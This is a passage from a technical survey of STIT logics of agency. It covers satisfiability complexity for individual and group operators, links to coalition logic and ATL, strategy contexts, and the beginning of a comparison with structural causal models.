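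With two agents, 0 and 1, it follows that □φ is equivalent to [1][0]φ. In the example of the cyclists Jade and Kai, Jade's cell at w₁ contains w₁ and w₃. Kai's cell is {w₁, w₂} at w₁ and {w₃, w₄} at w₃. "Jade sees to it that Kai sees to it that φ" therefore requires φ to be true in all four worlds, which is what "φ is settled" means. A language with at least two agents can thus treat □ as an abbreviation. Balbiani and colleagues did not know whether the same is possible with the deliberative operator.

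The order of the two agents makes no difference, because [0][1]φ is equivalent to [1][0]φ. This makes the logic a product logic, whose models are spaces with coordinates. For two agents, the model is a table in which Jade's choice picks a column and Kai's choice picks a row. Jade sees to it that φ when φ is true throughout the column. Since S5 is the logic of each coordinate, logicians write the two-agent logic as S5 × S5, or S5².

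### The cost of a second agent

Balbiani and colleagues proved that satisfiability in individual STIT is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more.

With one agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length. This model is the short certificate needed to show that satisfiability is in NP. With more agents, the proof uses a simpler form of the filtration used for Rong and Ding's result. It merges worlds that agree on every subformula of the given formula, and puts two merged worlds in the same cell for agent i if they agree on every subformula that begins with [i].

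A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, so at most 2ⁿ worlds remain after merging. The merged model still satisfies independence because, for any worlds w and w′, the original model has a world where agent k chooses as at w and all other agents choose as at w′, and merging preserves these matching choices. A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess a model of this size and check it.

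The problem is NEXPTIME-hard because Maarten Marx had already shown that S5 × S5 is NEXPTIME-hard. Having more agents does not make the problem easier, because one can add idle agents, each with a single option that rules out nothing, to any two-agent model without changing the truth value of any formula about the original two agents.

The second agent makes a real difference because NEXPTIME-complete problems provably lack fast algorithms, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems. For a formula of 30 symbols, the worst-case bound is about a billion worlds. Many specifications need only a handful, as the four worlds of the cyclists' example suggest.

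The same complexity classes apply to the deliberative operator, but the obvious translation between the operators doesn't prove this because it can make formulas exponentially longer. A deliberative formula means [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, which contains φ twice, so twenty nested deliberative operators would produce more than a million copies of the innermost formula. Balbiani and colleagues avoid this by introducing a new atom pψ for every subformula ψ and adding a settled equivalence that defines it. The translated formula then grows only polynomially.

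### Adding individual duties

Yuko Murakami gave complete axioms for the dominance ought in 2004. As van Berkel and Lyon restate them, they add the following to Xu's:

- ⊗ᵢ(φ → ψ) → (⊗ᵢφ → ⊗ᵢψ).
- □φ → ⊗ᵢφ. Whatever is settled counts as a duty.
- ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ. Ought implies can.
- ◇⊗ᵢφ → □⊗ᵢφ. An agent's duties are the same on every history through the moment.
- □([i]φ → [i]ψ) → (⊗ᵢφ → ⊗ᵢψ). If the agent cannot see to φ without seeing to ψ, then a duty to ensure φ brings a duty to ensure ψ.

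Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, reports that the logic is also decidable. Every formula consistent with the axioms has a finite model in which each outcome is worth 0 or 1. A computer can therefore test any formula by searching in parallel for a proof that it is contradictory and for a finite model of it, since one of the searches must succeed.

The finite models show that the language of individual duties can express little about the values of outcomes. In the example of Whiff and Poof, neither agent has a duty to push or a duty not to push, whether the two good outcomes are worth 10 and 6 or both are worth 1. No formula about individual duties distinguishes these two versions, although the pair ought to push in the first and has no such duty in the second.

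Murakami adds that the same axioms hold if each agent has its own scale of values. A consistency checker for individual duties therefore returns the same answers for a team with one goal as for competitors with opposed goals. A designer who wants the checker to distinguish the two cases has to write the difference into the formulas.

Adding duties doesn't raise the complexity class either. The merging proof also works for models in which the designer marks choices as allowed, if the list of subformulas includes [i]φ for each ⊗ᵢφ. A merged choice counts as allowed if it contains a world from an allowed choice in the original model. The list at most doubles, so the finite model is still at most exponentially large. The logic of individual duties is therefore NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, like individual STIT.

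### How groups turn into coordinates

Individual STIT is decidable for three agents, even though the product of three S5 logics, S5³, is undecidable, a mismatch that Balbiani and colleagues call intriguing. It arises because the operators of the two logics hold different things fixed. Suppose robots a, b and c each choose an action, and (x, y, z) stands for the outcome in which a does x, b does y and c does z. Each S5³ operator varies one coordinate and holds the other two fixed, whereas the STIT operator [a] holds a's coordinate fixed and varies the other two. With only two agents, varying one coordinate is the same as fixing the other, so the two kinds of operator coincide.

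Group operators bring S5³ back. The operator [{b, c}] fixes what b and c do and varies only a's action, which is exactly what an operator of S5³ does. Herzig and Schwarzentruber built their 2008 proof on this correspondence. They first show that for any groups J and K, whether or not they overlap,

[J ∩ K]φ ↔ [J][K]φ.

Suppose the members common to J and K make the same choices at worlds w and w′. Then J's choices at w are compatible with K's choices at w′, so by independence there is a world u where J chooses as at w and K chooses as at w′. We can therefore get from w to w′ in two steps, first to u, keeping J's choices, and then to w′, keeping K's.

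For the three robots, [a]φ is equivalent to [{a, b}][{a, c}]φ. The operator [{a, b}] varies c's action and [{a, c}] varies b's, so together they cover every outcome in which a's action stays the same. Repeating this step for each agent outside the group reduces any group operator to operators for "everyone" and "everyone but i".

One difference from S5³ remains. In a product model, the agents' choices fix a single point, but in a STIT model chance may leave several worlds open after everybody has chosen. Herzig and Schwarzentruber remove the effect of chance with a formula. For each atom p in the formula under study, they require

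□(p ↔ [Agt]p),

which means that p is true exactly when all the agents together see to it. Worlds that result from the same joint choice then agree on every relevant fact, and merging them produces a product model. A formula of S5³ is satisfiable exactly when its translation, together with these requirements, is satisfiable in group STIT.

An algorithm for group STIT would therefore decide S5³. No algorithm can do that, because the product logic can encode tiling problems, as Daniil Khaitovich's slides *Fixing group STIT* (2023) note. A tiling problem is to determine whether copies of tiles from a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite floor so that touching edges match. No algorithm can determine this for every set of tiles.

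The same argument works for any larger number of agents, so satisfiability in group STIT is undecidable for three or more agents. *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (Schwarzentruber and Semmling, 2014) gives the threshold as more than three agents, but the theorem it cites includes three. Adding operators for time or duties cannot make the problem decidable, because the larger language still contains all the formulas that make it undecidable.

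Herzig and Schwarzentruber also prove that, for three or more agents, no finite list of axiom schemas is enough to derive all the valid formulas of group STIT by the usual rules. Deleting every operator for "everyone" from such a list would leave a finite list for the product logic, and logicians had already proved that none exists for three or more dimensions. However, Yde Venema had given the product logic a finite proof system by adding a less natural rule, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjecture that group STIT has a similar system.

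### Which groups and which formulas are safe

One way to regain decidability is to limit which groups of agents the language has operators for. Few specifications need an operator for every group.

| Operators in the language | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| one agent, and □ | NP-complete |
| each of two or more agents, and □ | NEXPTIME-complete |
| each single agent, all agents together, and □ | decidable |
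| groups that form a chain, each containing the one before | NP-complete |
| every group of three or more agents | undecidable |

Adding an operator for the group of all agents preserves decidability, because the decidable temporal logic of Rong and Ding already contains this operator alongside those for single agents. With only two agents, these operators cover every group, so group STIT for two agents is decidable. A chain of nested groups can represent a strict hierarchy, such as a robot, its team, its warehouse and its company.

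Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjectured a general boundary based on how groups overlap. They expect the language to be undecidable if it contains three groups that, together with their three pairwise overlaps, form six different sets. Their example uses the groups {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {4, 5}, whose overlaps are {1, 3}, {4} and {5}. If the conjecture is right, three project teams that share staff in this way are enough to make a specification fall in the undecidable class. Three teams, no two of which share a member, are not enough, because all three overlaps are empty.

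A designer can instead keep all the groups and restrict how formulas combine. Schwarzentruber and Semmling study three fragments in which an operator [J] applies only to plain facts, never to another statement about agency. Their "can" formulas mean that some combination of such actions is possible. The fragments differ in where they allow "not".

| Fragment | Where "not" may apply to agency | Fixed number of agents | Unbounded number of agents |
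|---|---|---|---|
| dfSTIT | outside "can" formulas only | NP-complete | NP-hard and co-NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| dfSTIT2 | to see-to-it formulas, also inside "can" | NP-complete | NP-hard and co-NP-hard, in Σ₃ |
| boolSTIT | both | undecidable from three agents on | undecidable |

In the columns, "fixed" means the designer sets the number of agents before choosing the algorithm, and "unbounded" means the formula can mention any number of agents. A co-NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have short certificates. Σ₃, which lies within PSPACE, covers conditions of the form "some choice exists such that for every reply there is some answer".

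Consider three robots that must keep an aisle clear. A designer can use dfSTIT to state that a and b can do it together and that a cannot do it alone:

◇[{a, b}]clear ∧ ¬◇[a]clear.

The formula ◇([a]clear ∧ ¬[b]clear), which means that a can keep the aisle clear without b also ensuring it, belongs to dfSTIT2. But a rule that whenever a and b keep the aisle clear, c must turn the light green needs both uses of "not":

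□([{a, b}]clear → [c]green).

This becomes clear when the rule is rewritten as "it is not possible that a and b keep the aisle clear and c does not see to it that the light is green". Standing rules commonly have this form, as do obligations written as "in every outcome without a violation, the team sees to it that φ". This particular rule is easy to satisfy, and undecidability means only that no single algorithm decides every formula in the fragment.

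Formulas in boolSTIT never nest more than two operators, but limiting nesting depth does not guarantee decidability. The naming device that Balbiani and colleagues used for the deliberative operator gives each subformula a name and states under □ what each name means. It turns a formula with ten layers of group operators into a longer formula with two layers that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. An algorithm for two layers would therefore decide all of group STIT.

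Schwarzentruber and Semmling simplify their proofs by assuming that the agents' joint choice always fixes a single outcome. They argue that this costs nothing, since a designer can model chance as one more agent. (Their printed translation adds this agent to every group, which is a slip. It would make "everyone sees to it that φ" equivalent to φ, so chance has to stay outside the groups.)

For individual agents, a designer may need to describe only what each agent has the power to do, not what it actually chooses. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (Khaitovich 2022) gives complete axioms for a language whose only statements about agency concern what one agent can ensure or cannot prevent. This language suits a list of permissions on a computer network, but it cannot record which agent used its permission, so an auditor would need the full stit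 language.

### Changing what a group is

The proof of undecidability uses the definition of a group's choice as the intersection of its members' choices. Jan Broersen's XSTIT drops this definition, so a group's joint choice may rule out more than its members' choices do together. Payette (2014), in *Decidability of an Xstit Logic*, proves that the part of XSTIT without separate operators for time is decidable. The proof merges worlds that agree on a list of formulas, as for individual STIT, but this list contains more than subformulas. It resembles the Fischer–Ladner closure, which computer scientists use for logics of programs.

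XSTIT achieves decidability by weakening its account of groups. Even if Jade's and Kai's choices together leave a crash possible, the pair may still see to it in an XSTIT model that no crash occurs. An engineer building the two cyclists' controllers cannot learn from such a model which settings would produce that result.

A designer can also give up independence, another assumption of the proof, and let models leave out some combinations of choices. The group operators then match those of a logic of dependence that *Fixing group STIT* reports is decidable. But without independence, the checker would accept the draft about the valve, because a model could omit the case in which a opens the valve while b closes it. An inconsistency that the checker would otherwise have found would go unnoticed until the agents tried both actions.

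In *Plan-restricted group STIT logic*, Khaitovich tries to keep independence for individuals but relax it for groups. A set of agents acts as a group only on outcomes that fit a joint plan. On those outcomes, [G] has its usual meaning. On all others, the group is inactive and [G]⊥ is true, where ⊥ is a contradiction. In an example from the slides, a captor makes two prisoners play rock-paper-scissors every morning and kills the loser, but spares both if they draw. If they agree always to show paper, they act as a pair only when both do so. If one shows scissors, they act only as individuals.

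The idea addresses the philosophical objection that not every set of agents is a group. Because a group can be inactive on some outcomes and active on others, the model can also represent agents who could act together but don't. Khaitovich also hopes to solve the computational problem, and sketches a proof that the logic is decidable and has finitely many axioms.

That proof cannot succeed for the models as he defines them. Let ⟨G⟩⊤ mean that group G is active. The definition allows a group to be active on every outcome, which is what □⟨G⟩⊤ expresses. Adding this formula for every group leaves exactly the models of ordinary group STIT. An algorithm that decides the new logic would therefore also decide group STIT, which is impossible with three or more agents. Forbidding groups that are always active would not help, because one could still recreate an ordinary model among the outcomes where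 every group is active.

One of the printed axioms has a related fault. It carries over the equivalence of [J ∩ K]φ and [J][K]φ from ordinary group STIT, but if J is inactive, [J][K]φ is true for every φ, while [J ∩ K]φ may be false. Together with the other axioms, this axiom implies that every non-empty group is always active. The slides did mention that someone still had to check whether the axioms linking groups to their members would create problems.

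When one of Khaitovich's groups G is inactive, [G]φ is true for every φ, so a specification that uses [G]φ to test whether a team saw to the safety of a site would pass a team that never formed. *Fixing group STIT* recommends [G]φ ∧ ⟨G⟩⊤ instead. According to the slides, the logic also cannot distinguish a team that one member betrayed from a set of agents who never had a plan, a difference that would matter to an investigator.

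The logic of joint commitments by Cignarale and Rincon Galeana handles absent groups better. Its formula D_G⊤ is true exactly where the group G is present, and where G is absent, every statement that G is jointly committed to something is false. So the usual principle that a larger group secures whatever a smaller group within it secures holds only where the larger group is present.

The slides describe another repair, which adds to group STIT an "elsewhere" operator for what is true at every world other than the current one. The extended logic has a finite list of axioms, though one of its inference rules is unusual. The operator makes proofs easier to write down, but satisfiability remains undecidable because the extended language still includes every formula of group STIT.

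### What a checker can still do

Undecidability does not rule out programs that give the right answer for many specifications about groups.

If a specification is contradictory, a computer can eventually find out. The truth conditions of group STIT translate into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and a computer that lists the theorems of first-order logic one by one will eventually reach one that rules the specification out. If the specification has a finite model, a computer can find it by trying larger and larger models. The remaining specifications are consistent but have only infinite models, and on these both searches run forever, so a designer whose program has run for a week cannot tell whether it will ever finish. Schwarzentruber and Semmling cite an example by Agi Kurucz, a formula for S5³ that uses just four atoms and is true only in infinite models.

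The difficulty disappears if the designer limits the number of options each agent has. Lyon and van Berkel include such a limit as an optional condition in their logic for single agents, under which any k + 1 worlds must include two in the same choice cell. For groups, the limit also bounds how many worlds a model needs. Suppose the specification uses ten atoms and three robots have four manoeuvres each, giving 64 joint choices. Two worlds that result from the same joint choice and agree on all ten atoms satisfy the same formulas, so one of them is redundant. Since ten atoms allow 1,024 combinations of truth values, no model needs more than 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 worlds. There are finitely many such models, so a computer could in principle check them all.

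If each joint choice has only one outcome, the model has 64 worlds and the specification depends on 640 true-or-false facts. This problem suits a SAT solver, which searches for truth values that satisfy a propositional formula. Schwarzentruber and Semmling recommend SAT solvers for their NP-complete fragments, and with a fixed list of manoeuvres a designer can use them for any group formula. A negative answer then means only that no system with these manoeuvres meets the specification. That is what an engineer with three particular robots needs to know, but people writing an industry standard cannot assume that every manufacturer's robot has the same four manoeuvres.

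A program can always check whether a group formula holds in a given finite model. To evaluate [J]φ at a world, it looks up φ at every world where the members of J make the same choices as they do there. Doing this for every operator and world takes time at most proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the number of worlds. For ten agents with two options each and 1,024 worlds, that is about a million look-ups per operator. With thirty such agents, the model has about a billion worlds, so its size is the main obstacle to checking.

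## Translations to and from logics of games

Engineers who verify multi-agent systems often use logics of games, which describe what a coalition of agents can bring about. A translation between two logics replaces each formula of one with a formula of the other that is valid exactly when the original is. Translations let a designer use results and tools from one logic in the other. If no translation exists, one logic can express something that the other cannot.

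### What a coalition can bring about

Marc Pauly's coalition logic has one operator for each group J of agents. The formula ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Xφ means that the members of J can together choose moves that make φ true at the next state, whatever the other agents do. In each state of a model, all agents move at once, and their joint move determines the next state.

In the state where Jade and Kai cycle towards each other, ⟨⟨Jade⟩⟩X¬crash is false, because whichever side Jade chooses, Kai can choose the side that leads to a crash. But ⟨⟨Jade, Kai⟩⟩X¬crash is true. A group that can ensure each of two outcomes cannot always ensure them together. For example, Jade and Kai can ensure that they both keep left, or that they both keep right, but not the two at once. However, if groups J and K have no member in common, and J can ensure φ and K can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure φ ∧ ψ. This principle is called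 superadditivity.

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which replaces single moves with strategies. ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Gφ means that J has a joint strategy that keeps φ true from now on, and ⟨⟨J⟩⟩U(φ, ψ) means that J has a joint strategy that keeps ψ true until φ is true. ATL pairs each ⟨⟨J⟩⟩ with one temporal operator. Its extension ATL* allows any combination of temporal operators, as in "the robots can ensure that every request eventually gets an answer". The models of both logics are concurrent game structures, state graphs with a transition for each joint move.

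### "Possibly, J sees to it that next φ"

The first translation from coalition logic to a STIT logic came from Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006). Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009), in *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, give a version with a full proof:

- An atom p becomes □p.
- ⟨⟨J⟩⟩Xφ becomes ◇[J]Xφ′, where φ′ is the translation of φ.
- "Not" and "or" stay as they are.

"J can ensure φ next" becomes "possibly, J sees to it that next φ". The translation needs the "next" operator X because coalition logic can consistently state that p is bound to be true at the next state and false at the one after. Without X, this statement would become □p ∧ □¬p, a contradiction.

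In the STIT models, time must never end, and the choices of all the agents together must determine the outcome. A designer who needs to model chance can add it as another agent.

Broersen and colleagues show that every theorem of coalition logic has a provable translation by deriving the translation of each axiom. Superadditivity follows from the independence of agents, because some history combines coalition J's choice with coalition K's. For the other direction, they turn a game model into a STIT model. Each world is a finite record of play that lists the states visited and the joint moves made, including the move at the last state. Two worlds belong to the same choice cell of J if they differ at most in the last joint move and each member of J makes the same last move in both.

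Broersen and colleagues prove the translation correct for a logic in which a group's choice may rule out more than its members' choices do together. That logic is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents. But in the models they construct from games, a group's choice is the intersection of its members' choices, so the translation is also correct for ordinary group STIT. The translated formulas form a decidable fragment of group STIT, which is undecidable as a whole.

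This one-step translation is not enough for ATL. Suppose a robot can keep a door shut by pushing against it at every stage. Then ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G shut is true, but ◇[r]G shut is false, because [r] fixes only the robot's present choice and leaves it free to let go later. *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2006) therefore translates ATL's operators into Horty's operator for strategic ability, which means that some strategy available to the group guarantees the result. Ramírez Abarca found the details of such an embedding missing from the literature and sets them out in *From ATL to Stit Theory* (2023).

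### What game logics leave out

The formulas of coalition logic and ATL are true or false at a state, so they have the same truth value on every history that passes through it. Suppose the law requires Jade to keep left, and let "left" be true at the next state if Jade did so. Before Jade chooses, ⟨⟨Jade⟩⟩X left is true on every history, including those on which Jade breaks the law. [Jade]X left is true only on the histories where Jade keeps left. A designer needs a formula of this second kind to state that an agent met or violated a duty.

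Herzig and Schwarzentruber describe the operators of coalition logic and ATL as fusions of three separate operators, for possibility, agency and time. STIT keeps the three apart, so a designer can leave out the possibility operator and describe what an agent is doing.

In *Coalition games over Kripke semantics*, Balbiani, Gasquet and colleagues infer that a logic containing coalition logic is strictly more expressive than it, since satisfiability in the larger logic is NEXPTIME-complete. Complexity is weak evidence for this, because it rules out only a short translation back into coalition logic, and only if the two logics' complexity classes differ. For STIT, Jade's two histories, which share a state but differ in whether Jade complies, prove directly that it is strictly more expressive than coalition logic.

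An engineer with an ATL tool can recover part of what is missing by recording each agent's last move in the state. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(left → φ), evaluated before the choice, means that keeping left guarantees φ. If the formula was true and the log records that Jade kept left, an auditor can conclude that Jade saw to it that φ. However, no ATL formula combines these two conditions unless the designer adds a new recorded fact for each such verdict.

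### Why claims about ability are easier to check

Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for coalition logic, EXPTIME-complete for ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*. All three are decidable for any number of agents, even though they have an operator for every group.

Group STIT is undecidable because formulas such as [{a, b}][{a, c}]φ compare different groups' choices within one moment. Translated formulas cannot make such comparisons, because X follows each group operator and the subformula after X is evaluated at a later state.

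A checker for coalition logic can therefore check one state at a time. Suppose the specification is that a can ensure φ, b can ensure ψ, and a and b together cannot ensure χ. By superadditivity, the pair can ensure φ ∧ ψ. Since they cannot ensure χ, some next state must satisfy φ ∧ ψ ∧ ¬χ. The checker tests whether this shorter formula is satisfiable and can then reuse the memory for the next test.

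A company that only wants to limit what its agents are able to do, such as which pairs of them can authorise a payment, can use coalition logic and avoid the added complexity of STIT.

### STIT formulas on game structures

Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, take the opposite route by keeping the STIT language and interpreting it on the structures that engineers already use for ATL. A trace is an infinite sequence that alternates between states and joint moves. The choice cell of a group J at a trace contains every trace that starts in the same state and in which J's members make the same first moves. The formula [J]φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace in that cell.

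These game structures may be non-deterministic, meaning that one joint move can have several possible results. Boudou and Lorini prove that a formula is satisfiable on such a structure exactly when it is satisfiable on a tree of moments with discrete time. A designer can therefore describe a system as a finite graph and still reason about the infinite tree of its possible futures.

The language includes "next", "until" and settledness. With operators for all groups, satisfiability is undecidable for three or more agents, even if no group in the formulas has more than two members. With operators for individuals only, it is 2EXPTIME-complete. The problem is at least that hard because the language contains CTL*, a standard logic of branching time that has the same complexity. The decision procedure works as follows:

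1. List the parts of the formula, their negations and a few formulas that "until" requires.
2. Represent each state by a set of consistent descriptions, one for each kind of history that passes through it, and group them into choice cells for each agent. The number of possible representations is doubly exponential.
3. Build an automaton that reads infinite trees of such representations. It accepts a tree only if successive states fit together and every "until" formula comes true as required.
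4. Test whether the automaton accepts any tree at all.

The language has no operator for duty, but a designer can add marked choices without leaving 2EXPTIME. Let okᵢ be an atom that is true at a state if agent i has just made an allowed choice. Then ⊗ᵢφ becomes □(Xokᵢ → φ), and i violates a duty on exactly the histories where Xokᵢ is false. Two further conditions must hold at every moment:

- ◇Xokᵢ. The agent has an allowed choice.
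- □(Xokᵢ → [i]Xokᵢ). Nobody else's choice affects whether i's choice is allowed.

The translation makes a formula only slightly longer, so Boudou and Lorini's procedure also decides specifications with individual duties. These specifications cover Rong and Ding's language except for its operator for all agents together. The procedure uses full trees, which Rong and Ding's axioms do not capture.

The choice between full trees and other models matters whenever an agent can delay. Ciuni and Lorini compare several kinds of model for a temporal STIT logic with operators for individuals and for all agents together. They prove that three of them validate exactly the same formulas: models made of time-points, models made of times and worlds, and bundled trees, which may leave out some of the histories in a tree. With discrete time, these also agree with interpreted systems. Full trees validate more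 formulas, such as

□G(φ → ◇Fφ) → ◇G(φ → Fφ).

If φ is "the review is still outstanding" and is bound to be true at the next stage, the formula requires a history in which the reviewer, who can always delay once more, delays forever. Bundled trees and interpreted systems can both leave out that history.

Ciuni and Lorini think this can be an advantage. In their example, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. After the second agent defects, the first is certain to stop cooperating for good eventually, with no upper limit on how many rounds this may take. A full tree cannot represent such a player, because it contains a history on which the player cooperates forever. In a game structure every infinite trace counts, so a designer who wants to exclude endless delay has to write that assumption into the formula.

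As in models of a single moment, a program can check a finished system even if the formulas have operators for every group. Whether [J]φ is true on a trace depends only on the first state and the first moves of J's members. A program can therefore start with the innermost group operator, check the temporal formula inside it for each state and each combination of J's moves, record the results as a new fact, and work outwards. This takes memory polynomial in the size of the structure, if the structure is listed explicitly. Model checking for ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, because the program also has to determine whether a suitable strategy exists.

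### Strategies that stay in force

A history shows what an agent did but not what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a junction where no pedestrian appears. Its movements fit both a plan to stop for pedestrians and a plan to ignore them. A moment and a history therefore do not determine whether the robot is following a plan that keeps pedestrians safe. Horty saw that this could be handled either by considering every strategy that fits the history or by evaluating formulas relative to a strategy as well as a moment and a history.

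Thomas Brihaye and colleagues' ATL with strategy contexts allows the second solution. A strategy context lists the strategies that agents are currently following. The formula ⟨·J·⟩ψ means that J can adopt a strategy that guarantees ψ given the strategies already in force, and J keeps to it while ψ is evaluated. Another operator releases agents from their strategies.

In ordinary ATL, the formula "the guard can ensure that the courier is always able to leave" is evaluated without holding the guard to a strategy when checking the courier's ability, so the courier must be able to leave whatever the guard does. With strategy contexts, the courier only has to be able to leave while the guard follows the chosen strategy.

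Troquard and Walther, in *On satisfiability in ATL with strategy contexts*, use this language to define a strategic version of "J sees to it that ψ". The definition drops the strategies of all agents outside J and requires ψ to hold on every path consistent with the strategies J's members are following. An auditor could apply it to an AI agent whose program is available, since the program determines what the agent would do even in situations that never arose.

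Troquard and Walther give this as one of four candidate definitions in *ATL with contexts*. The definitions differ in whose strategies remain in force inside ψ. Suppose a supervisor sees to it that a robot will be able to close a valve, while a third agent may interfere. If the definition releases the third agent from its strategy, the robot needs one plan that works against any interference. If the third agent remains committed to a strategy, the robot can have a different plan for each strategy the third agent might follow. The four definitions agree if the formula releases all agents from their strategies before ψ is evaluated.

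This expressive power makes satisfiability undecidable for three or more agents. Changing one agent's strategy while keeping the others fixed is the same as varying one coordinate of a product model, so the language can encode the product logic that makes group STIT undecidable. Troquard and Walther prove undecidability even for the language without the release operator. Model checking is still decidable, but it is 2EXPTIME-hard, and the known upper bound is non-elementary, meaning that it outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

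Troquard and Walther also identify a fragment that a computer can decide in exponential time. In essence, the fragment can express that a coalition has a strategy but not that it lacks one. Troquard and Walther translate this fragment into ATL with explicit strategies, where strategies have names. An agent can then drop a named strategy and resume it later, whereas a strategy released from a context is lost. Names are also useful for delegation, because one agent can tell another which strategy to follow.

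Strategy logic lets formulas quantify over strategies and assign them to agents. It can express that two agents follow the same strategy, or that no agent would gain by changing its own. Its satisfiability problem is undecidable and its model checking is non-elementary. Satisfiability becomes decidable if each claim about strategies is limited to one temporal goal, but the restricted language cannot express that an agent would gain nothing by changing its strategy, because that requires comparing two outcomes.

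### Knowing which move to make

ATL's usual semantics assumes that every agent knows the current state. An agent who sees only part of it may have a winning move without knowing which move it is, like the agent betting on the hidden coin. Broersen and colleagues illustrate this with Ann, who is blind and wants the light in a room to be on. In one room, a button turns the light on if it is off and otherwise leaves it on. In another, a switch reverses the light's state. In either room, Ann can also do nothing. The light is off in both rooms, and Ann presses the button in the first and flips the switch in the second.

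| Formula | Meaning | Button | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇[Ann]X on | some choice of Ann's ensures that the light will be on | true | true |
| K◇[Ann]X on | Ann knows that some choice does | true | true |
| ◇K[Ann]X on | Ann can make a choice that she knows will do so | true | false |
| K[Ann]X on | Ann knowingly sees to it that the light will be on | true | false |

The earliest extension of ATL with knowledge can express the formulas in the first two rows but not the one in the third, because its knowledge operator relates whole states. Broersen and colleagues instead use a knowledge operator that relates pairs of a state and an action, as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen later did for the subjective ought. The resulting logic has a complete set of axioms. An agent can use a duty to turn on the light as an instruction only in the room with the button.

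For longer plans, a strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same move wherever the agent's observations are the same. If strategies depend only on the current observation, a finite system has finitely many of them, and a model checker can try them all. But if a team's members have different partial views and remember everything they have seen, model checking for ATL is undecidable. Partial information can therefore remove model checking's usual advantage over satisfiability.

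Memory causes a further problem when one claim about ability contains another. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici (2019), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, point out that agents in ATL* start collecting observations afresh at the inner claim, even if they are supposed to have perfect recall. For example, a robot that has learned which of two corridors is blocked would lose that knowledge at an inner claim about what it can do next. An auditor needs to know how a tool models an agent's observations and memory before relying on its verdict that the agent could have fulfilled a duty.

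### Dominance duties and equilibria

Game theorists usually predict behaviour with Nash equilibria. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no agent would get a better outcome by changing only its own choice. The dominance ought instead compares an agent's choices across everything the others might do. The table applies both concepts to earlier examples, assuming that agents do not choose at random.

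| Example | Dominance duties | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Jade and Kai, safe outcomes worth 1 and crashes 0 | none about which side to take | both left; both right |
| Jade and Kai, only "both left" worth 1 | each keeps left | both left; both right |
| Whiff and Poof | none about pushing | both push; neither pushes |
| Angela and Bob, either of whom can save the swimmer | each attempts the rescue | every outcome in which at least one does |
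| Two companies' agents on a shared network, each in its own interest | each floods the line | both flood |

With the ordinary values, Jade and Kai have two equilibria, and neither has a dominance duty to take either side. Jade cannot decide what to do from the equilibria alone, since Jade keeps left in one and right in the other. The cyclists need a convention to settle on one equilibrium, such as a traffic law or a plan both have adopted. Once Jade can rely on Kai to keep left, Jade's best choice is also to keep left.

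A designer can state this dependence as a conditional duty, such as "if Kai keeps left, Jade ought to keep left". To evaluate this duty, one discards the histories where Kai keeps right and applies the dominance ought to the rest. An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when every agent complies with its conditional duties, given what the others actually do. An equilibrium may therefore be a poor standard for a team, as when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes.

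The values in the second row of the table make keeping left a duty. Both riding on the right is still an equilibrium, because neither rider improves the outcome by switching sides alone, but the dominance ought rules it out. In the rescue, the dominance ought requires both Angela and Bob to enter the water, while an equilibrium allows one of them to rely on the other. The dominance ought suits agents that cannot predict each other, while agents with good grounds for their predictions can use equilibrium reasoning.

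Equilibria are also useful for testing a convention before companies adopt it. If each cyclist expects the other to keep left, neither has a reason to deviate, so the rule needs little enforcement. A rule that both network agents hold back their traffic gives the best combined outcome, but each company's agent would gain by breaking it. The network operator would have to monitor compliance and penalise violations, which requires stating which agent actually flooded the line.

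## Comparison with causal models

To penalise the agent that flooded a shared line, a network operator first has to establish whose traffic caused the congestion. The nearest question in STIT logic is which agent or group saw to it that the line was congested. Many computer scientists who study causation instead use structural causal models, which Judea Pearl developed and which he and Joseph Halpern used to define when one particular event causes another. According to the master's thesis *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, few people have studied how the two approaches relate. The two approaches can give different answers about who caused what, even with only two agents.

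### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and factors outside the model supply the values of the remaining variables, which are called exogenous. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the example of a car that a human and a driving assistant control together. Apart from the exogenous variables, which determine whether there is an obstacle and whether the human is paying attention, the model has four equations:

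- The human keeps driving unless there is an obstacle and the human is paying attention.
- The detection system sends a signal if there is an obstacle.
- The assistant keeps driving if the human does and there is no signal.
- The car collides if there is an obstacle and both the human and the assistant keep driving.

Suppose there is an obstacle and the human is distracted. The equations then determine everything else: the system sends a signal, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision.

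An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and recalculates the other variables. The formula [X ← x]φ means that φ is true after X is set to x. If an intervention switches off the signal, the assistant keeps driving and the car collides, so the signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. The assistant's braking is also a but-for cause.

The but-for test fails when a backup would have produced the same result. Halpern's modified version of the Halpern–Pearl definition deals with many such cases. It counts X = x as an actual cause of φ under three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

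- X = x and φ are both true.
- There is a set W of variables such that φ becomes false if X is changed while W is held at its actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The set W is called the witness. If it is empty, X = x is a but-for cause.

### Three votes for a motion

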